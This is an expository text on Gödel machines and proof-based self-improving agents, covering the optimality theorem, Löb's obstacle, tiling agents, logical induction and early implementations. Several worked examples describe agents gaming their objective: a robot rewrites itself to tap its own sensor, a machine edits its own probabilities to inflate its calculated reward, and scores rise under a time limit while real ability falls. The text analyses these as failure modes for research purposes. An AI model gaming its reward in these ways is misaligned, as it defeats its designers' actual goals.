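The utility function also includes losses that the O() bounds for the other two systems leave out. AIXI(t,l)'s setup phase counts as a constant in its bound, however long the phase takes. In the lever example, the machine loses one unit of reward for each step of the same setup, which is why it can prove that it should stop.

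HSEARCH or AIXI(t,l) can still serve as the initial solver of a Gödel machine, which will replace it once it has proved that another strategy is better. Until then, the solver shares its processor with the proof searcher and so runs more slowly than it would alone. The unimproved searcher also has to find the first improvement to itself, with the full slowdown factor of 1/P(w). If the shortest suitable technique is the ten-instruction one above, finding that first proof could take up to 1.5 million years.

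## What the Global Optimality Theorem proves and what it assumes

A Gödel machine carries out the first rewrite it proves useful. This looks greedy, because the search might find a much better rewrite a little later. Schmidhuber addresses this concern with his Global Optimality Theorem, Theorem 4.1 in the Gödel machine paper.

The theorem assumes that the utility function u can be written formally and that the axiom system A is consistent. It states that whenever the machine runs a switchprog after proving a target theorem, starting that switchprog has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another later.

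The proof is short. The utility of continuing to search already includes every rewrite the searcher would later make. If a later rewrite made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that a consistent system could not have proved it. The Global Optimality Theorem therefore adds only one step to the target theorem, which is to infer that it is true from the fact that it was proved.

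A similar theorem holds for the relaxed target theorem, guaranteeing that running switchprog is at least as good as waiting. Two equally good versions of a subroutine could then replace each other repeatedly, as long as the swaps don't reduce reward.

### Later rewrites

Schmidhuber argues that the target theorem accounts for later rewrites as well as the next one, which may replace the proof searcher itself. He is answering the objection that later rewrites could do damage. The utility of switching covers the rest of the machine's life, including all the changes the new software will make. The machine needs no separate proof about improving the improver, or about improving that process in turn, because such changes matter only through their effect on u. He calls this the collapse of all meta-levels into one, and in a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, he describes it as the main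 point of the self-referential design.

The guarantee applies to the total reward, not to each later change. A rewrite that gains 1,000 units of reward but leads to a later mistake that loses 300 still passes the test, because the net gain is 700.

A proof must also include at least a rough prediction of the later changes. This is easy if switchprog deletes the proof searcher. If the searcher survives, the proof must show that the searcher's future rewrites will bring real gains, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) identifies this obstacle in a closely related design.

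### A worked example

Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left at time t1, and its solver earns 1 unit of reward every 100 steps. The searcher has found a rewrite that takes 10,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. Afterwards the machine will earn 1 unit every 50 steps, which is the maximum rate according to one of the axioms.

If the machine waits, the searcher might find a rewrite that reaches the same maximum and takes no time. The table compares the options.

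| What the machine does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 10,000 |
| Switches now | 19,800 |
| Waits 5,000 steps for a free rewrite | 19,950 |
| Waits 20,000 steps for a free rewrite | 19,800 |
| Waits 50,000 steps for a free rewrite | 19,500 |

With L steps left, switching now earns (L − 10,000)/50, or L/50 − 200. A free rewrite after d steps earns d/100 + (L − d)/50, or L/50 − d/100. Switching now is therefore better only if d is greater than 20,000, however many steps the machine has left beyond that.

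If the later rewrite is d steps away and takes c steps instead of none, switching now is better when d + 2c is greater than 20,000. A later rewrite that takes 4,000 steps is therefore worth waiting for only if it is less than 12,000 steps away, and one that takes 10,000 steps is never worth waiting for.

The proof must therefore show that the new program earns twice as much and that, in its next 20,000 steps, the searcher will not find a rewrite that loses no reward. It must also show that the searcher will not find one with a small loss soon enough to matter.

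One way to show this is to trace the searcher's operation, since the axioms describe its code. Tracing 20,000 steps takes at least 20,000 lines of proof. If each line takes 100 steps to write, the proof takes 2 million steps, twice as many as the machine has left.

A general fact can make the proof much shorter. For example, each proof technique starts with an empty proof, so if proving any target theorem takes more than 20,000 steps, the searcher cannot prove another rewrite in time. Alternatively, the axioms might imply that no software can earn reward faster than the old rate without first spending 10,000 steps on preparation without reward. Waiting would then only delay the higher rate, whatever the searcher found.

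The proof can also account for uncertainty. Suppose that an input may arrive in the next 1,000 steps and that, if it does, the searcher will have a free rewrite ready at the end of them. If it does not, the machine can still make the original rewrite. By waiting, the machine loses 10 units, since it earns 10 in that time instead of 20, but a free rewrite would save 200. Switching now is therefore better if the probability of the input is below 5%.

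Without the axiom about the maximum, the proof would have to rule out much more. Suppose some program could earn 1 unit every 10 steps, and the present rewrite would delete the searcher. The machine would do better to wait for that program even if finding it took 890,000 steps.

### Better than waiting, not best of all

The theorem compares a proven rewrite only with what the present searcher would do if it continued. Schmidhuber writes that such a rewrite has "no local maxima". He also says in the Serious Science lecture that the proof implies that no better alternative rewrites exist, but the theorem does not show this.

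In the example, suppose a free rewrite exists but the searcher would need 50,000 steps to find it. Switching now is then globally optimal in the theorem's sense, even though the machine would earn 200 units more if it had the free rewrite at time t1.

The paper acknowledges this limit, saying that the theorem expresses optimality with respect to whichever initial proof searcher the designer chooses. Oddly, a worse searcher makes it easier for a rewrite to count as optimal, because there is less to gain by waiting. If the searcher would never find another rewrite, any improvement is globally optimal.

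The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. A machine that spends its whole life searching without success satisfies it trivially. (How long a successful search takes is a separate question, which the theorem leaves open.)

In *Godel Machines*, Michael Zhang writes that assuming a searcher that can compute this expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He argues that if a Gödel machine would amount to general artificial intelligence, building one must be as hard as building general artificial intelligence. The searcher only has to compare two utilities, but even that can be hard. In the example above, the comparison required knowing what the searcher would find in 20,000 steps.

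### Consistent axioms can be false

The theorem assumes that A is consistent, but its proof needs the target theorem to be true. Consistency is enough to ensure this if:

- the machine and its environment are deterministic;
- the machine has a known, finite life;
- a program can compute the utility exactly;
- the axioms about the world are true and determine what happens at every step.

Under these conditions, a finite calculation determines which option is better by following both to the end of the machine's life and comparing the results. A can express every step of this calculation, so it can prove the correct answer. If the target theorem were false, A could prove both the theorem and its negation, so A would be inconsistent.

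This argument fails if the machine can live forever. Let S be a consistent system of arithmetic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "S contains a contradiction" leaves the system consistent. But the enlarged system proves the false statement that a program searching S for a contradiction will eventually find one.

Suppose an immortal machine relies on this enlarged system. Its present software will earn 10 units of reward in total, and the environment will give it 1,000 units if the search ever succeeds. The machine can prove that it should stop everything else and run the search, so it will search forever and earn nothing.

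False axioms about the environment are a more ordinary danger, and they can cause a harmful switch even in a machine with a short life. In the worked example, suppose the new program really earns 1 unit every 200 steps, not every 50 as the axioms state. The axioms are consistent and the proof contains no logical error, so the machine switches and earns 4,950 units instead of the 10,000 it would have earned by keeping its old program.

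A worse failure is possible if the switch leaves the searcher in place. Suppose the axioms imply that a reward will arrive at a certain step, and the instruction state2theorem records that none did. The proof system then contains a contradiction, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The searcher can therefore prove a target theorem for any switchprog, however harmful.

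Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions. If an axiom gives a reward a 99% chance of arriving, a missing reward is unlikely but doesn't contradict the axiom. Since real hardware makes errors, he suggests that a realistic machine should treat even its theorems as true only with some probability. But a machine with the wrong probabilities can still choose a harmful rewrite.

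If the environment axioms are weak, the machine may be unable to prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber's sample theorem about future inputs holds for every probability distribution in M, the set that the axioms allow. If target theorems must also hold for every distribution in M, and M contains every computable distribution, then for any rewrite that changes the machine's outputs, M includes an environment that rewards the old outputs and punishes the new ones. No such rewrite is better in every environment in M, so a sound system cannot prove that it is. To prove such a rewrite useful, the machine needs either a smaller M or weights for how likely each distribution is.

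### When the goal itself changes

The theorem also covers rewrites of the utility function, which must be justified under the current one. Suppose the axioms imply that a delivery robot earns 1 unit for each parcel and nothing for anything else. The robot could replace "total reward" with "parcels delivered" to shorten its later proofs. All later rewrites would then be judged by the new function, so the proof must show that the switch leads to more reward as measured by the old one.

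The proof requirement protects the utility function as the designer wrote it, which may not be what the designer wanted. Suppose a certain input signal brings reward, as in Schmidhuber's sample axiom. A robot might discover that it can produce this signal by tapping its own sensor. If tapping earns more reward than doing its job, a rewrite that makes the robot tap all day can be globally optimal.

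### Useful rewrites that have no proof

Some target theorems may be true but unprovable in A because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited resources must ignore the improvements these unprovable theorems would justify. He adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem.

Here is an example of a useful rewrite without a proof. An immortal machine has two levers, and its utility is its long-run average reward per step. The left lever gives 1 unit per step. The right lever gives 2 units per step until a program that lists all the proofs in A finds a contradiction, and nothing after that.

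The machine now presses the left lever. It could rewrite itself to press the right one and switch back if the rewards stop. If A is consistent, the rewrite doubles the machine's average reward. But a proof in A that the rewrite is better would also prove that A is consistent, and A cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The machine therefore stays with the left lever.

The relaxed target theorem solves this problem. The new behaviour earns an average of 2 if A is consistent and 1 if it is not, the most any behaviour can earn in each case. The machine can therefore prove that switching is at least as good as waiting. But if a contradiction would also disable the left lever for any machine that had ever used the right one, switching could be worse, and the relaxed theorem would not help either.

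Schmidhuber says that if no provably good rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. The levers are a counterexample, because anyone who believes that A is consistent can see that the right lever yields more. The designer could add "A is consistent" as an axiom, but the enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency, so someone could build a new pair of levers for it.

Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle, because it does not rule out proofs about individual programs, such as Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. Schmidhuber concedes that perhaps only trivial improvements are provable, in the extreme sense of "trivial" that the theorem suggests, but adds that scientists consider many such results far from trivial. He also notes that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many inputs, while a typical Gödel machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

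The second reply is right for a deterministic machine whose axioms determine everything that happens. Because the machine's life is finite, following both options to the end always settles which is better, so every true target theorem has a proof. But that proof may take longer to write than the machine has left, and a proof completed after t1 is useless.

Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, so "globally optimal" cannot mean "best possible" in general. The theorem matters less to a machine with a finite life, because the faster programs may be slower on finitely many inputs, and those may be the only inputs the machine ever receives.

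### Gates that accept or reject improvements

Proof checking is one way to decide automatically which proposed changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no program that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject every other change.

To see why, suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program p outputs 0. The proposed replacement q first reconstructs its own text, much as the self-printing program does, and runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1. The gate has therefore either accepted a program that scores no higher than p or rejected a program that scores higher.

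Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. They extend it to a search that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals that contains at least one. Every such search fails on some lists, even if it can read the code that generates them. Letting the gate make random choices does not help either if it must be right with probability at least two thirds in every case.

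A proof-based gate with a sound proof system never accepts a change that is not an improvement. But Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. Although a program can list all the provable improvements by going through all proofs, no program can list all the real ones, because some of them replace a program that runs forever, and no general method can identify all such programs. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable ones would produce a list of all the real ones, which is impossible.

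This result does not carry over directly to every Gödel machine. In the general form of the argument, a program's score depends only on its outputs, not on how long it takes to produce them. So doubling the speed of the proof searcher, a typical Gödel machine rewrite, would not count as an improvement. The argument also relies on programs that may run forever, whereas a typical Gödel machine has a finite life.

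A perfect gate is possible when running time and the number of proposals have fixed limits. It runs each proposal up to the time limit and picks one that scores higher than the current program within that limit. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate before answering, which takes longer than the limit allows.

A series of changes can still raise a program's timed score while making the program worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the time limit on all of them, so its timed score is 0. Each change lets it solve one task within the limit but makes it fail another. After five changes, its timed score is 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

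If a Gödel machine's utility function were the timed score, the machine could make the same changes and prove each one useful. The Global Optimality Theorem would still hold, because it concerns only the score in the utility function.

### Does the theorem apply to language models?

Zhang and colleagues claim that the optimality guarantee transfers to their self-inspecting program, which they present as a model for self-improving language models. The guarantee applies only to the version that uses the Gödel machine's proof check and proof search, which is why Schmidhuber's theorem covers it. They also repeat a weakness in his proof by claiming that consistency makes the proved comparison true.

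Their original version evaluates a change by simulating the program for a limited number of steps. Zhang and colleagues say that such a program gives up global optimality and can approach it only as the number of steps grows without limit. They also use Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

They also claim that a Gödel machine keeps its ability to inspect and modify itself through every rewrite. This follows from their definitions, under which a sequence of rewrites is "viable" only if every program before the last still has this ability. If a Gödel machine proves that it should delete its proof searcher and press a lever forever, that rewrite is globally optimal, but the machine can make no further proof-based changes.

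Zhang and colleagues also do not claim that current language models meet the conditions. In the studies they review, models predict their own behaviour only to a limited extent and judge their own errors unreliably. Zhang and colleagues found no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Agents such as Gödel Agent rewrite the code around the model but not the model itself. The theorem would apply to such an agent only if the agent's axioms described the model as well as the code, and if every change were proved better than continuing without it.

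## Whether a proof-based agent can approve a successor like itself

A Gödel machine that keeps its proof searcher after a rewrite will rewrite itself again whenever it proves another target theorem. To prove that the first rewrite is worthwhile, it therefore has to prove something about the later ones. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the machine from arguing that the later rewrites will be improvements because it will have proved them to be improvements. Anyone else who trusts the machine's axioms can accept that argument.

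Löb's theorem affects every agent that acts only on proofs. Ordinary incompleteness leaves some unusual rewrites without a proof, such as the one with the two levers, but the problem from Löb's theorem arises with the most ordinary kind of rewrite, in which the agent keeps its way of making decisions.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares study the problem in an agent simpler than a Gödel machine. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component called the suggester, which proposes alternatives. Because the suggester may be sophisticated but unreliable, the agent accepts a proposal only if it comes with a proof, in a formal system T, that the proposal's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

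Suppose such an agent controls the valves in a greenhouse. Today it can install new software that uses less electricity and follows the same rule about proofs. Keeping the old software and leaving the valves alone is worth 10 units. The argument for installing the new software is:

1. If the new software leaves the valves alone tomorrow, the result is worth 11 units.
2. If it does anything else, T proves that this action is at least as good as leaving the valves alone.
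3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. Installing the new software is therefore worth at least 11 units.

T can prove the first two steps from a description of the greenhouse and the code, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the third.

### Löb's theorem

Let □φ stand for the statement "φ has a proof in T". T can express this statement because a proof is a string that a program can check. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

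The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof in T, then φ". The template method that lets a program print its own text also produces ψ. T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If ψ has a proof, then T can check that proof and so also proves □ψ. Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, the two together give a proof of φ. T can carry out this whole argument, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
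2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with line 1, this gives □ψ → φ.
3. Line 2 is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
4. By checking that proof, T also proves □ψ.
5. Lines 2 and 4 give φ by modus ponens.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is "0 = 1". In that case □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent", so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1.

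Suppose one possible action in the greenhouse is to flood the building, which is worth nothing. Let φ be the false statement that flooding is at least as good as leaving the valves alone. To rule out flooding by the argument above, T must prove □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove φ. T may well prove that flooding is worse, but it still cannot rule out a proof of φ, because an inconsistent system would prove both statements and T cannot prove that it is consistent.

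The agent needs the same implication for every action its successor might take. Fallenstein and Soares point out that T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

Adding "whatever T proves is true" to T as an axiom creates a stronger system, and the axiom covers only T. One can write an axiom that covers the enlarged system itself, but it makes that system inconsistent.

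### Successors that nobody can predict

The agent would not need the third step if it could predict exactly what its successor will do. For example, if it knew that the new software would open one valve by a quarter, it could evaluate that action directly. In general, it cannot predict the successor's actions, because the successor will receive new inputs and may find actions that the present agent has not considered.

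Reasoning about such successors is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee what smarter minds will do. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, state as a principle that a result about trust must allow for a successor whose choices its predecessor cannot predict. The trust must therefore come from general properties of the successor, just as we can expect a strong chess program to beat us without knowing its moves.

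The first detailed treatment, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. The paper studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals. It calls them tiling agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way of formalising such agents runs into Löb's theorem, a difficulty the paper names the Löbian obstacle.

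### The procrastination paradox

An agent that could assume its successor's proofs were true would have a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting changes nothing.

If the agent waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. If everything the agent proves is true, the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting is as good as pressing, and the agent waits. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

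If the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it cannot assume that its later proofs are true, so the argument for waiting fails. The agent then takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any way around the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox arises only if the future is unlimited and the goal has no deadline. If the button has to be pressed by step 100, an agent at step 100 has no later self to rely on. The paradox also disappears if every delay makes the outcome worse, because pressing now is then better than waiting, even if the later self can be relied on.

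### Does the obstacle block the Gödel machine?

Schmidhuber answers that the target theorem already covers all later rewrites. It does, but this makes the theorem harder to prove if the new software keeps an open-ended proof search, because the machine must then show that rewrites nobody has found yet will not do too much damage. The general argument for that is "whatever the axiom system A proves is true", which A cannot prove about itself.

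Fallenstein and Soares conclude that Gödel machines face the Löbian obstacle. They also find a difficulty in evaluating the option of not switching. The machine must prove that switching is strictly better than continuing with its present software, which also relies on A. If A were inconsistent, the present searcher could find a "proof" for any rewrite, and by luck that rewrite might be the best one possible. A cannot rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares say the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than continuing.

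That conclusion is too strong. The machine with the lever can prove, without assuming that A is consistent, that it should stop its setup and press the lever. The new program deletes the searcher, so no later rewrite can do harm. If the machine kept its searcher, even a faulty proof would take time to write, and no rewrite could make up for the reward lost in that time.

A finite life also weakens the obstacle. In the remaining time, the searcher can only complete proofs up to some length n, and A can prove for any particular n that no contradiction has a proof that short. The logician Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that such a proof need not check every string of n bits, but its length still grows with n, so approving a successor takes more work the longer the proofs it may use. For a deterministic machine with a finite life and complete axioms, the only obstacle is therefore the time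 that approval takes.

An immortal Gödel machine can also put off pressing the button forever for a different reason. Suppose its utility is 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 otherwise, and its initial solver never presses it. The machine may press only after proving that pressing is strictly better than continuing to search. Suppose some proof technique could prove this no matter when it started. Then the searcher could use the same technique later, so continuing would also lead to a press. Both options would have utility 1, and the target theorem would be false. If A is sound, no such technique exists, and a machine that depends on techniques of this kind never presses the button.

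The relaxed target theorem, which requires only that switching be at least as good as not switching, avoids this because no outcome is worth more than 1. A reward of 1/t for pressing at time t also avoids it, because pressing later earns less.

### Comparing two futures

A Gödel machine has to prove only that switching is better than not switching, not that its later rewrites will be good. If the same later rewrites would happen whether or not it switches, their effects might cancel out.

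Suppose the solver earns 1 unit every 100 steps, and switchprog would replace one of its subroutines so that it earns 1 unit every 50. The searcher stays the same, so with or without the switch, it will find another rewrite after d steps, which replaces the whole solver and leads to a further reward of X. Ignoring the few steps needed for the switch, the machine earns d/50 + X if it switches and d/100 + X if it does not. Switching is better for every positive d, whatever X is. This holds even if A is inconsistent and the later rewrite is a disaster, because the machine makes that rewrite either way.

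This argument requires the searcher to make the same later rewrite at the same time in both futures, which is a strong condition. The rewrites can differ because proof techniques can read the solver's code, and every later target theorem compares a rewrite with the software then in use. For example, a program that earns 1 unit every 70 steps would improve on the old solver but not on the new one. Once the two futures contain different rewrites, X no longer cancels out.

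Switchprog could enforce the match by continuing the old search on a copy of the old memory. This uses extra memory, and the search would still be for improvements to a solver the machine no longer uses. It also works only if the new solver's actions do not change the inputs the old search would have received.

Faster proof search is harder to justify in this way, although Schmidhuber suggests that such a proof may be easy. Suppose a faster searcher makes the same rewrites as the old one, but sooner. This helps if the rewrites are improvements and hurts if they are harmful, so the proof again needs some assurance that A's theorems are true. The comparison therefore helps to justify limited changes to the solver, but is not much help with changes to the proof searcher, which are what distinguish a Gödel machine from HSEARCH.

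### Systems that vouch for weaker systems

A system can prove that a weaker system is sound. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series of systems that starts with T₀ = ZFC. Each later system (T₁, T₂ and so on) adds the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅.

After seven rewrites, the agent has reached T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. Starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ allows a million rewrites, but the number is still finite, and every successor can prove less than its predecessor. The designer also must believe the systems are consistent. The usual argument for this assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

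Benja Fallenstein showed in 2013 that there are also infinite sequences of sound systems in which each system can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only theorems stating that some condition holds at every time t, where a program can check the condition for each t separately. One such condition is "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". An agent with such a sequence can keep approving successors indefinitely.

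Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total reward can take this form if later rewards count for less and less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward at step t has weight 1/2^t. After 10 steps, the remaining weights sum to 1/1024, so the first 10 rewards determine the total to within that amount. Comparing two totals then becomes a series of statements about finite periods.

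"The button gets pressed at some time" does not have the required form, because no finite period without a press refutes it. The restriction therefore blocks the argument for endless waiting, but it also prevents an agent from relying on its successor to complete a task with no deadline. Fallenstein and Soares proved their results for their own agent and had difficulty extending them to Gödel machines.

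### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a method called parametric polymorphism, which replaces the fixed numbers in the descending series with an unspecified number κ. The agent accepts an action if its proof works for any sufficiently large κ. Its successor uses the same rule with κ − 1 in place of κ. Because κ has no fixed value, the two agents can have the same code, and the chain of successors never reaches a last step.

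One reader suggests, in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a 2014 post on extending the method, that some agent in the chain will eventually discover that κ is too small. The reply is that such an agent never discovers anything about κ, so it can always approve another agent like itself.

The guarantee is weaker, however, because the agent's proofs show only that things go well for as many generations as κ allows, not that they always go well. For any actual value of κ, the justification ends after κ generations, as it does in the numbered series.

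### Probabilities that refer to themselves

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed another approach, which gives up certainty. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about those probabilities. Under their reflection principle, if the probability P(φ) of a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, then the statement "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

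The strict limits prevent contradictions. A sentence λ that amounts to "λ has a probability below 0.5" shows how. If P(λ) were 0.3, the principle would give probability 1 to the statement that P(λ) is below 0.5. That statement is λ, so P(λ) would have to be 1. By the same reasoning, if P(λ) were 0.7, it would have to be 0. P(λ) must therefore be 0.5. The system then assigns probability 1 to "P(λ) lies between 0.499 and 0.501", and likewise for any narrower range around 0.5, but it leaves undecided which side of 0.5 the value lies on.

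Christiano and colleagues proved that such an assignment exists, but no program can compute it, so Demski and colleagues consider even a result that used it somewhat unrealistic. The assignment doesn't remove the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that an agent based on this system can put off pressing the button in almost the same way as an agent that relies on proofs.

### Logical induction

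Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a computable alternative in 2016, called a logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them, and revises those probabilities as it computes for longer.

Probabilities are usually considered unreasonable if a person who bets by them would accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. Someone who gives a statement and its negation a probability of 60% each would pay 60 cents for a bet on either one that pays $1 if it wins. The two bets together cost $1.20, and only one pays out. A reasoner with limited time cannot avoid every Dutch book, because that would require knowing all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from the inductor while risking a limited amount.

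This requirement is enough for a form of self-trust. After running for n stages, a logical inductor assigns a probability to the statement that its formal system has no contradiction with a proof of up to f(n) steps. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, this probability approaches 1 as n increases, even though the inductor has not proved these statements. Strategies that bet on a contradiction keep losing money, and the inductor adjusts its probabilities accordingly.

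The guarantees concern the long run, so the inductor may still be badly wrong when it has to decide about a particular rewrite. Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything. They also point out that at any time the inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is longer than any of those sentences. The inductor therefore has no probability for a full description of its current beliefs, though an agent may need one to plan for the beliefs it could hold later.

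### Tiling without proofs

Demski and colleagues' 2025 paper gives positive results for agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. In the paper, an agent tiles if it has no reason to change its own later decisions.

Many agents fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he pays the agent $100 if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, that agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

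Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations together. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its behaviour, not on how it produces that behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because all the decisions come from a single calculation, so no later agent makes choices that an earlier one must trust.

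In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately. This can go wrong when the choices have to match. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it may choose red both times.

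Demski and colleagues prove that this second kind of agent also has no reason to modify itself if such failures do not occur and several other conditions hold. They compare a self-modification, which forces one later choice, with an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. The forced choice cannot be better than the best available choice, which the agent expects to make later anyway, so the modification gains nothing. The agent does not need to know in advance which choice that will be.

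The conditions are demanding. Each self-modification may change only one response, and it may not force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that this requirement almost violates their own principle about unpredictable successors.

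The theorem also assumes that the agent can calculate expected utilities about its own calculations, which is difficult with limited computing time. Demski and colleagues suggest using a modified form of logical induction for this. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a version that deals with the problem of size. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this version and some further conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem.

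## Attempts to build a self-improver that relies on proofs

Löb's theorem limits what a Gödel machine can prove about its successors, but anyone who tries to build one meets more basic problems first. A working machine needs:

- a programming language whose programs can inspect and change their own running state;
- a formal model of that language, from which the machine can prove what its code will do;
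- axioms for the goal and the environment;
- a prover that finds useful proofs in the time available.

Self-modifying code was common when memory was scarce. Programmers gave it up because they could not foresee all its effects, and many modern languages hide a program's internals or restrict access to them. Bas Steunebrink, then a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, thought that automated reasoning might make the practice safe again, since the machine could work out the effects itself.

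### A specification that a programmer can use

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber write that they know of no earlier full implementation. They also list three problems with the 2003 design. Its utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, which is awkward to program. Its target theorem includes the switchbit but leaves the link to switchprog implicit. The design also does not specify how the machine's memory represents the environment, the lifetime and the rewards.

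Their solution uses continuations. A continuation is a representation of what a program will do next, such as "run A, then run B, and depending on the result run C or D". The new utility function takes a state s and a continuation c:

u₀(s, c) = E_env [ r₀(s, env) + E_next [ u₀(s′, c′) ] ]

Here r₀(s, env) is the reward in state s if the environment is env, and s′ and c′ are the state and continuation after the next instruction. The function calls itself once per instruction until none are left and the machine's life ends. Most instructions bring no reward because they read no input. If a program reads an input, calculates for one step and reads another input, and each input brings 1 unit of reward with 70% probability, the utility is 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 = 1.4.

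The subscript 0 means that the machine uses the utility and reward functions in its present memory, even when it evaluates a future state. It therefore cannot justify running a switchprog on the grounds that the switchprog would install a utility function that assigns higher values.

The probabilities of the different environments, however, come from the state under evaluation, because the machine has to update them as it learns. Taken literally, this would let the machine raise its calculated reward just by editing the probabilities. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to an environment that gives 1 unit of reward per input and 90% to one that gives none. A switchprog that changed the 10% to 100% would raise the calculated reward per input from 0.1 to 1 without changing the world. The formula therefore also needs a rule that only evidence may change the probabilities.

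The revised target theorem compares two continuations:

u₀(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u₀(s, {run the scheduler})

The scheduler is the program that alternates between the solver and the proof searcher, so the right-hand side means carrying on as before. Because switchprog may overwrite the scheduler, its last instruction must start a scheduler, old or new, if the machine still needs one.

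Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest two ways to look for such a theorem. The searcher can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the right form, as in the 2003 design. Or it can generate a candidate switchprog, for example one that applies a standard compiler optimization, and run both continuations on a copy of the memory until it determines which is better or the deadline passes.

The second method cannot rely on simulation alone, because simulating the rest of the machine's lifetime would take up that lifetime. The simulated searcher would also start its own simulations. The machine has to stop simulating early and prove something about the remaining steps.

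Steunebrink and Schmidhuber say that adding a proof searcher to an existing solver is always harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher only takes a fixed share of the processor's time, say 50%, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. After the first rewrite, however, the addition can do harm. They warn that a badly chosen utility function can lead the machine to a poor program. False axioms can do the same.

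### An interpreter that can inspect itself

*Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), also by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, takes two requirements for self-inspection from the computer scientist Christian Queinnec. A program must be able to obtain its own variables and continuation at any time, and to change the functions that make up the interpreter, which is the program that runs it.

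The chapter starts from the lambda calculus, a minimal language with only three kinds of expression. Its first interpreter takes an expression and an environment, which in this context is a table of the variables' values:

1. For a variable, it looks up the value in the table.
2. For a function λx.M, it produces a procedure that waits for a value, adds it to the table under the name x, and then evaluates M.
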